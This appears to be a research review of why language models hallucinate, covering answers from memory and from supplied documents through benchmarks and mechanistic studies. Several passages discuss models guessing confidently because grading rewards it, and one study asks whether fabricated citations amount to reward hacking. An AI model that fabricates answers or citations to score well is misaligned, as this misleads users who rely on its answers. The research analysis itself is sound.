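o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. If its original answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so abstaining on those questions was justified.

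A second experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered twice, checked whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who chose methods only by accuracy would reject this one.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. With stated rules, the double-checking method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the method never abstained there and only picked the better of two answers. Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. Without the double check, all four models scored below zero at a penalty of 3, so each would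 have done better by abstaining on every question.

This shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not that models guess because of how tests are graded. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Grading would have to influence models through developers, who choose data, training methods and model versions partly by test scores. This very likely happens, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how large the effect is.

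Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate two possible causes of invented citations, a lack of knowledge and an incentive to guess. The study asked open-weight models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known sources, some for obscure but real ones, and some had no real source. A model that invents citations only because it can't recall real ones should behave similarly on the last two groups. Naboulsi predicted before collecting the data that post-training would increase invented citations most where the incentive to guess should be strongest. Post-training raised the overall rate from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the increase wasn't concentrated there.

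Asking for citations had a much clearer effect, raising the rate of invention by 41.5 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models across fifteen versions. Training that rewards answers for looking well sourced could produce this pattern. So could ordinary training to follow instructions, since it teaches models to supply citations on request. Naboulsi calls the incentive explanation possible but unproven, and says that a proper test would have to change the reward during training. Zhang and colleagues did change the reward and found the effect that the incentive explanation predicts, but their models had documents in the prompt, so they weren't answering from memory alone.

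### Familiar names

Post-trained models do decline some questions, and research on their internal workings suggests one way this can fail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produced particular answers. They built a more readable approximation of the model from features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how one feature strengthened or weakened another.

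Researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features in one language model was active by default when the model received a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppressed this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball" because the "can't answer" features were suppressed. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, those features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model made up an answer.

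This suggests how a hallucination could arise without tampering. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model hasn't learned the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. If this account is right, the riskiest questions are probably about moderately well-known people and places, because their names appear many times in the training data but the requested fact may appear once or never.

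The interventions are good evidence that this pathway affects answers in this model. They don't show what share of the model's hallucinations come from the pathway, because the researchers studied a small number of chosen prompts. The approximation also misses some of what the model does, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models may work differently.

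Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before replying, a model has a raw score, or logit, for every possible first token. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive difference predicts an answer, and this test matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

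In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. However, it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a subset of the model's components, typically about 5% of them. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but even a thousandfold increase in the abstaining components barely reduced answers to unanswerable ones.

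A small classifier that read these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at choosing between answering and abstaining. The models therefore contained useful information about whether a question was answerable, and their replies didn't fully reflect it.

The two studies describe the process in nearly opposite orders. In Anthropic's account, the model declines to answer by default, and familiarity with the subject turns that default off. Nguyen and colleagues describe an early push to answer that a later signal fails to stop. Both could be right, because the studies used different models and methods. They also used different questions. Two of Nguyen and colleagues' three datasets come with text to read, and the unanswerable questions in the third have no definitive answer for anyone. None of the three datasets isolates the case of the small museum, where the fact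 exists but the model hasn't learned it.

### Teaching a model new facts

A museum that wants its chatbot to know the ticket prices might fine-tune a model on them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues found that this can make a model hallucinate more. They first checked which factual questions a version of Google's PaLM 2 could already answer, then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it without documents.

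The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as a fall in hallucinations followed by a rise. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists this study with three others from 2024 that found models struggle to acquire new facts through fine-tuning.

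One likely explanation is that training on unknown facts rewards the model for stating things it has no basis for, and it then does the same on other questions. PaLM 2 is long obsolete, so it's uncertain how large the effect would be in the models of late 2026. The result also concerns facts that a model has to memorise, so it doesn't apply in the same way to training on prompts that already contain the relevant document, as in RAFT.

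### Scores in late 2026

Current models know far more but still guess, some much more often than others. The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), tests factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. It reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

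Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or answered partially on about 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is roughly 57% (12 out of 21). Of its correct and wrong answers combined, about 13% were wrong.

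Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When these models lack the answer, they nearly always abstain or answer only in part. Neither has one of the top three net scores, which implies that they answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, so a low rate evidently doesn't require a large model. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) has found that accuracy on this benchmark rises strongly with size among open-weight models, as one would expect if larger models remember more rare facts.

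Progress over the past year has been fast. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that a version of Gemini 3 Pro soon afterwards reached 54% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 88%. About 40% of all its responses were therefore wrong. The October 2026 version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's score of 67 is a larger improvement than a direct comparison with earlier scores would show.

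Higher accuracy hasn't always come with a lower hallucination rate. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out in the net score. In a later Artificial Analysis snapshot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was less accurate than Fable 5.1 but had a net score of 44, one point higher, so it must have given fewer wrong answers.

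The best model for answering from memory depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the t = 0.75 case, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model with Gemini 4's hallucination rate of 4% could beat that by answering only half the questions correctly. It would get 4% of the other half wrong, which is 2% of all questions, and score 50 − 3 × 2 = 44.

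## Why models depart from documents they have been given

Giving a model the right text removes much of the need to guess but doesn't prevent every error. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 replies that six models wrote from provided documents. Annotators marked every stretch of words that the documents didn't support, even if it was true. They found at least one unsupported stretch in 43% of the replies.

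The models had three tasks. They answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from a table of facts and a few customer reviews. The annotators sorted the unsupported text into conflicts with the source (intrinsic hallucinations) and baseless additions (extrinsic ones), and divided each into evident and subtle cases:

| Type | Source | Model's reply |
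|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the injured travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | The government can refuse "disparaging" trademarks | The law prohibits "disqualified" ones |
| Evident addition | The restaurant offers takeaway | It offers takeaway and delivery |
| Subtle addition | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

Additions were clearly more common than conflicts, especially in question answering.

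The rates varied enormously between models and tasks. The table gives the share of replies with at least one unsupported claim:

| Model | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 5.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | 22.5% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 65.4% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3% | 31.3% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.6% | 46.0% | 86.0% |

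All six models date from 2023 and are obsolete, so the corpus is now a better guide to the kinds of error than to their frequency. Some of the rates also depend on a labelling decision. The models often treated empty fields in the business data as "no". For example, if the field for outdoor seating was empty, a model might write that the restaurant had none. Niu and colleagues counted such statements as unsupported claims, and these make up 59% of the claims they marked in GPT-4's business descriptions.

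### When the passage and the model's memory disagree

One possible cause is parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. Researchers test for it by changing a fact in a passage and checking which version the model gives. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer throughout a passage with another name, date, number or place. In one altered passage, the United States enters the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The researchers counted only questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

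Researchers fine-tuned versions of T5 to answer questions from a passage, then tested them on passages in which the original answer had been replaced. A version trained on general questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. Many other replies matched neither the original answer nor the replacement. For example, when a passage was altered to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "the crazy chicken", a model answered "the oiled bird". Some of these failures may come from clumsy edits, since human readers picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

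Longpre and colleagues summarise the results with a memorisation ratio. If p_o is the share of replies with the original answer and p_s the share with the substitute, then

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

For the model trained on general questions, this ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The memories that interfered seem to have come mostly from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

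Models fine-tuned on less relevant passages also returned to the original answer more often. If a training passage doesn't contain the answer, the model can get the question right only from memory, so training rewards it for ignoring the passage. The ratio also rose with model size. On familiar questions, it went from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

General-purpose models from 2024 behaved differently. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six of these models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, first without a document and then with one. The researchers altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, so in some cases only the model's first answer was right, and in others only the document was.

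| Model | Repeated a false document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These models rarely stuck to a wrong answer when given a correct document. They much more often repeated false information from a document, which is an error only if the aim is to be correct. By the definition of faithfulness used here, the models in the first column were doing what they should.

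The models were less likely to follow a document if its figure was far from the one they gave without it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 30 when given the correct document and 45 when given an altered one, but answered 20 when the document said 3, 12 or 300. It also followed documents less often when it had assigned a high probability to its own answer. In the subject where this effect was largest, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability was associated with a 4.5-point fall in how often it followed the document.

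Occasionally a model gave neither its earlier answer nor the one in the altered document. For example, one model first answered that a US congressman became chairman of a committee in 1975. When given a document altered to show 1987, it answered 1977.

When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to adhere strictly to the document and not to use previous knowledge, it followed the document more often than when they invited it to use reasonable judgement.

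Tests of faithfulness usually include the stricter kind of instruction. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) told 18 models to use "only the information provided in the context". For about a thousand of the questions, the context was a long, coherent text supporting a false claim. One question asks why a tree branch floats. Its context says that wood is magnetic, and the magnetic answer is scored as correct. The benchmark also includes documents that lack the answer or contradict each other. On all three tasks combined, the best model from each of seven developers scored between 30.3% and 76.8%, and larger models weren't consistently better.

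The paired test by Zhang and colleagues provides newer evidence, from October 2026. Its accuracy figures imply that, even in pairs where Google's Gemma-4-31B correctly chose when to answer and when to abstain, it gave the wrong answer in about 7% of pairs when the passages were true and 50% when they were counterfactual. The shares were 6% and 45% for Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning, and 7% and 52% for Llama-3.3-70B.

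Recent open-weight models often fail to repeat a false statement from a passage, even when instructed to answer strictly from the text. The figures don't show where the wrong answers (those that don't match the passage) came from, but memory is the most likely source, because the same models rarely made such mistakes with true passages.

### Additions that seem helpful

Conflict between the source and the model's memory can't explain most of the errors in RAGTruth, because most of them add to the source without contradicting it. Niu and colleagues labeled 29% of the unsupported claims in answers to questions as probably true, such as the name of a local official whom the passages didn't name. They still counted these claims as hallucinations, because models often get such details wrong and may have outdated knowledge.

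Many of the claims that models add to a document are inferences. *CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates sentences that restate facts from sentences that explain, evaluate or draw conclusions. GPT-4 generated conversations based on a text, and annotators labelled 2,516 sentences. The text did not support 13.9% of the factual sentences and 64.8% of the inferences.

The second figure depends heavily on how strict the standard is. Tang and colleagues borrowed three criteria from the way courts treat circumstantial evidence:

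| Criterion | What it requires | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A person could reasonably believe it | "It probably closes on Mondays for cleaning" |
| Grounded | It also follows logically from the text | "Free entry makes it a good choice for a school trip" |
| Unequivocal | It is also the only reasonable reading | "A school would have to come on another day than Monday" |

Only 2.6% of the inferences failed the first criterion. Another 62.2% passed it but failed the second, so they were plausible guesses. The failure rate is therefore about 3% or 65%, depending on whether plausible guesses are acceptable. Tang and colleagues would accept such guesses from a fictional character. They would apply the second criterion to an ordinary assistant and the third to a system that gives medical or legal decisions.

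Models also differ in how much they infer. An automatic version of the labelling classed a third of GPT-4's statements as inferences, and 60% of those were unsupported. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, half were inferences, and 80% of those were unsupported. Unsupported inferences made up about 20% of GPT-4's statements and 40% of Gemini's. Both models are old, but the comparison shows that a model can become more faithful just by restating the documents instead of inferring from them.

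Models may add claims that the documents don't support because people like fuller answers. In the MTRAG study, human preferences between two answers had almost no correlation with a common faithfulness score, so training on such preferences wouldn't discourage plausible but unsupported additions. Niu and colleagues found more unsupported claims in longer replies, and found that these claims mostly appeared towards the end of answers and summaries. Once a model has used everything relevant in the passages, it has to either stop or add something else.

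Some of the material that models add to their answers seems to have no source at all, even in their stored knowledge. Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, looked for support for each generated sentence in the retrieved passages and then in the five most similar documents from the training data. Even for the largest model, Falcon 180B, about 25% of the output that contained a correct answer was supported by neither source. For Pythia 12B, the share was nearly half on one dataset.

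The true shares may be lower, because five documents are a tiny sample of a training set, and the search for Falcon used a similar public collection instead of the actual training data. However, people who checked a sample of the correct but unsupported sentences agreed with the automatic verdict 98% of the time. Many of the unsupported sentences combined the right names with false or nonsensical statements.

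### Similar passages and longer contexts

Even when a model answers from the documents it was given, it can use the wrong one. Suppose the museum's chatbot finds both this year's price list and last year's. The two have almost the same wording, and an answer from the old list would look as well supported as one from the new list.

The company Seekr tested this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, which are nearly identical from year to year. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports the results for two models:

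| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row covers only the questions the models answered. Most of the loss came from the search step, which often returned the wrong year. The fall between the first two rows happened even though the correct statement was in the prompt. Seekr used attribution, a way of tracing which document influenced an answer, and found that models had drawn on the wrong document.

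This second effect is small and uncertain. On 80 questions, Llama made eight more errors and Qwen made four more, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The mechanism is still plausible, and checking answers against the documents as a whole wouldn't catch these errors, because one of the documents does contain the figure. The figure has to be checked against the right document.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added the four most similar documents to the one that contained the answer. Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct document fell from 93.9% to 84.3%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 94.1% to 92.2%. The extra documents also weakened the influence of false ones. GPT-4o repeated a false document 58% of the time when that was the only document it had, but 38% of the time when the false document was one of five.

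This experiment made the prompt both longer and more confusing, so it can't separate the two causes. RAGTruth suggests that the effect of length depends on the task. Summaries averaged 0.29 unsupported claims for the shortest third of news articles and 0.44 for the longest third. In question answering, the average stayed at about 0.5 regardless of passage length. Niu and colleagues suggest that news articles become harder to understand as they get longer, while the more structured inputs of the other tasks don't.

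These texts are short by the standards of late 2026, when many models accept hundreds of pages. RIKER, a benchmark discussed in the next section, measures fabrication at much greater lengths. The position of the relevant text may matter too. Tang and colleagues cite *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which reported that models of the time used the middle of a long prompt least well.

### What happens inside the model

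A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the documents. Feed-forward layers work on one token position at a time, and earlier research suggests that they hold much of a model's stored knowledge. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final total.

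In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used this division to study hallucinations in Llama-2-7B's replies from RAGTruth. They focused especially on copying heads, which tend to raise the output probability of the tokens they attend to.

They measured the two influences separately. For each attention head, they took the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention and calculated how similar their internal representation was to that of the token the model was producing. A high score suggests the head's information reached the output. For each feed-forward layer, they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities just before and after the layer, and measured how much the two sets differed. A high score means the layer changed the prediction a lot.

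In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average score was higher for faithful replies than for hallucinated ones. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads. Late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated replies than in faithful ones.

These are only correlations, so the researchers also interfered with the model. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. As controls, they made the same changes to other heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. Changing the suspected components reduced the probability that the model gave to faithful replies significantly more than changing the controls did.

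This is good evidence that faithful replies depend more on the copying heads than on similar heads nearby. It is weaker evidence about what causes ordinary hallucinations, because a tenfold increase is far outside a layer's normal range, and a drop in the probability of faithful replies could just mean more gibberish.

A second experiment tested this explanation more directly by trying to prevent hallucinations. When the two scores suggested that the model was about to hallucinate, a program strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward layers. GPT-4o judged the resulting replies somewhat more truthful. Some decoding methods that favour the document, covered in a later section, have a similar aim.

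In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases, the model's attention heads had focused on the relevant part of the document, according to GPT-4o. The information was then lost before it reached the output. Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress copied information, but they didn't test this.

The common summary of their account, that stored knowledge overrides the document, is probably too strong. The feed-forward score measures how much a layer changed the prediction, not whether the change was a remembered fact. When the model could also answer the question from memory, its feed-forward layers changed the prediction less than they did in hallucinated replies. The opposite would be more likely if remembered facts were the main problem. The result fits better with Stolfo's finding that some unsupported text has no identifiable source.

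The two scores are also far from reliable for detecting hallucinations. Sun and colleagues combined them into a detector and measured how well it ranked hallucinated replies above faithful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama-2-7B's replies in RAGTruth, the detector reached 0.75, compared with 0.73 for RAGAS, which uses only the text. On a second dataset, the detector reached 0.79 and RAGAS 0.66. The study covered no model above 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger and newer models work the same way.

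### Should a model repeat a false document?

FaithEval rewards a model for answering that wood is magnetic when a document says so. Many people would object that a good assistant shouldn't do this, and Wu and colleagues argue that a model should weigh a document against what it has learned. They point to Google's AI search summaries, which in 2024 advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found satirical or mistaken pages. The argument is strongest for information such as drug doses, where repeating a misprint could injure someone.

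Longpre and colleagues argue that models should follow the document. People who supply a text expect answers consistent with it, and they can't trace an answer that comes from somewhere else. Facts also change after a model's training ends. If a document gives a museum's new opening hours and the model replaces them with the old ones, it introduces an error. The model has no sure way to tell whether a document that contradicts its training is more recent or contains a misprint.

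ClashEval's results give a rough idea of how often documents would have to be wrong before a model did better answering from memory. GPT-4o answered 57.8% of the drug questions correctly from memory and 86.3% with a correct document. If it always followed the document, and every false document led to a wrong answer, memory alone would do as well once about a third of the documents were false. For recent news, where it scored 8.8% from memory and 97.1% with a correct document, the break-even point is about 91%. Few real collections contain false documents at anywhere near these rates.

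A model can follow the document in some cases and its own knowledge in others. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions with and without the document, then kept whichever answer had the higher probability relative to other answers produced the same way. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but so did the rate at which the model rejected a correct document in favour of its own wrong answer, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Their test deliberately contained far more false documents than normal use would. In an ordinary collection, where most documents are right, the same method could easily introduce more errors than it corrects.

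The third option is to report the conflict. A chatbot could reply, "The leaflet gives a maximum of 300 mg, but that is much higher than the usual dose, so please check with a pharmacist." This reply is faithful to the leaflet and still warns the user. The model has to detect the conflict first. Longpre and colleagues found some sign of this even in T5, which was less confident after the substitution in 74% of cases on its training questions.

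Documents can also conflict with each other, and FaithEval instructs models to answer "conflict" when they do. That rule is crude for real search results, where the best reply depends on the type of conflict. If one page is out of date, the user wants the newer figure, but if the pages express different opinions, the user should probably hear both. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a dataset in which people labelled the type of conflict among the top ten Google results for a question.

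When a model has a specific reason to doubt a document and the stakes are high, the best policy seems to be telling the user about the doubt. Otherwise, following the document and naming it as the source is a sensible default. Correcting the document without telling the user is the hardest policy to defend, even when the correction is right, because the user can't distinguish the correction from a hallucination.

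### Reasoning models

By late 2026 many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This might be expected to help, since the model has a chance to check the document first. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve Qwen models both with and without reasoning, and in ten of them reasoning made unsupported answers more common. The table gives results for five of the twelve:

| Model | Answered without sufficient evidence, no reasoning → reasoning | Abstained despite sufficient evidence, no reasoning → reasoning |
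|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% → 41.2% | 26.6% → 6.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.8% → 56.4% | 8.1% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 5.8% → 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% → 17.3% | 5.6% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4% → 53.5% | 5.6% → 3.4% |

Reasoning made most of these models answer more often, whether or not the passage contained the answer. This helped when the answer was there, most clearly for Qwen3-8B, and hurt when it wasn't. Qwen3.5-9B is a striking exception. Size can't explain it, because larger and smaller models from the same family got worse.

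Reasoning had less effect on how the newest models handled false passages. In the pairs with counterfactual passages, the share of wrong answers described above rose with reasoning from 45% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with a rise from 25% to 38% for the older Qwen3-8B. All of these are open-weight models from one developer.

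## What models do when the documents lack the answer

The museum's page gives no adult price, so a chatbot has to recognize that the price is missing to answer "And for me?" properly. This is a different skill from reading accurately, because a model can find the closing day in a single sentence but has to check every sentence to establish that there is no adult price. A prompt of several hundred pages contains far more sentences to check.

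The model could respond in at least four ways:

| Reply | Origin | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "Adults pay €12" | Invented, because €12 is a typical museum price | No |
| "Adults pay €15" | Remembered from training | No, even if it's true |
| "I can't find an adult price" | Abstention | Yes |
| "I can't find an adult price, but under-18s get in free, so your daughter won't need a ticket" | Partial answer | Yes |

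Even researchers often can't tell whether a model invented a price or remembered it.

Some replies fall between answering and abstaining. "Probably about €12, but I'm not sure" gives a price that the documents don't support. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) would probably still count it as an abstention, because a reply only has to express enough uncertainty to qualify. Studies that grade such replies differently can therefore report different abstention rates for the same behaviour.

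### Deciding whether a text is sufficient

To study this problem, researchers need to know which texts contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location.

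The definition doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, so a live system can apply it. A page that gives the wrong ticket price therefore counts as sufficient for a question about the price. But the text has to settle the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

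Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label texts as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simpler method, which only checked whether the known answer appeared in the text, matched them on 81%.

They then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B on three sets of questions. They sorted replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, which they called hallucinations. When the texts were insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially if a question required combining several facts. All four models are now obsolete, but Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency to answer without evidence in most of the open-weight models they covered in their paired test in 2026.

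The leading models also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of these correct answers. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined a fact in the text with one the model already knew. For example, one text listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role itself. The study counts all of these answers as successes, although they aren't faithful to the text.

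Some may also be labelling errors. Gemini labelled 55.4% of the texts in the Musique dataset as insufficient, although the questions came from the part of Musique meant to be answerable from those texts. The 115 cases used to check the labels came from other datasets, so the 93% accuracy measured on them may not hold for Musique.

### Why an insufficient text can make things worse

Models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident.

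The better evidence for this is that wrong answers remained so common when the texts were insufficient, even though the models could have abstained, as they often did without documents. The fall in abstentions alone doesn't prove it, because some of the texts contained the answer, so a perfect model would also have abstained less.

Two things might explain such an effect. A passage on the right subject supplies names and numbers that look like answers. If the museum's page also mentioned a €5 audio guide, a model might offer €5 as the ticket price. The passage may also make the subject seem familiar. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that familiar names could switch off the model's default of declining to answer, and a page about an obscure museum might do the same even if it lacks the requested fact. Neither study tested this.

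### Questions about things that don't exist

When the documents are real, it is hard to tell whether a model invented a detail they lack or recalled it from its training data. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) avoids this problem with a test called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented entities and facts, then uses fixed templates to turn them into documents and questions. The database contains every fact in the documents, so the program can score replies without human annotators or an LLM judge.

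Most of the questions can be answered from one document or by combining several. The rest test for fabrication. Some of these are about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, such as the ticket price at a museum that doesn't exist. Others are about a detail missing from a particular document, as in the adult price example. The fabrication rate is the error rate across both kinds. Because the facts are invented, a fabricated answer is neither supported by the documents nor true in the real world.

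Roig tested 35 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. The prompts contained about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents, and the longest were therefore roughly 150,000 words. With repeated runs at four settings, the experiment used 172 billion tokens. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that each of eight models achieved at each length:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
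|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.1% | 9.7% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At the shortest length, the best result was 1.19%, most other leading models scored 5% to 7%, and the median was about 25%. These are best cases, because Roig chose the most favourable setting and hardware for each model after seeing the results. Small differences also mean little, since the same model scored 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same hardware.

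Every model tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than 10% of the time. But only 11 models were tested at that length, including just two of the seven that had stayed below 10% at the shortest length. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, was not one of the 11. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the best open-weight models could do at that length.

Roig calls prompt length the strongest driver of fabrication, but the typical change between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens was modest. The rate rose in 19 of 26 models and fell in seven, with a median rise of about 4 percentage points. The more serious risk is a sudden collapse like that of GLM 4.6, whose results at shorter lengths showed little sign of it. A developer who plans to use very long prompts needs to test the model at that length.

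Roig also argues that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size. Size is a poor guide, since Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more often than the 8-billion-parameter version, but family isn't a very good one either. Rates in the GLM family ran from 1.2% to 16.3% at the shortest length, with the later versions 4.6 and 4.7 doing worse than 4.5. Rates among Qwen models ran from 7% to 57%.

### Good readers that still fabricate

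RIKER measures fabrication separately from grounding, which is accuracy on questions whose answer is in a single document. Two models that would score about equal on a test with only answerable questions can behave very differently when the answer is missing. GLM 4.5 Air scored 91.5% on grounding and Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.2%, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated an answer to 3.4% of the questions about facts that didn't exist, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 49.5%.

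Roig concludes that reading documents well and resisting fabrication are distinct abilities. The evidence supports this in one direction, since reading well didn't keep models from fabricating. However, all seven models with fabrication rates below 10% also had grounding scores above 90%, so none of them got a low rate by abstaining on every question. Roig suspects that their developers trained them specifically to resist fabrication, but has no information about their training.

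### The effect of temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model selects the next token. At zero, it always takes the most probable one, and developers often choose this setting for factual work. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig takes this to mean that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models.

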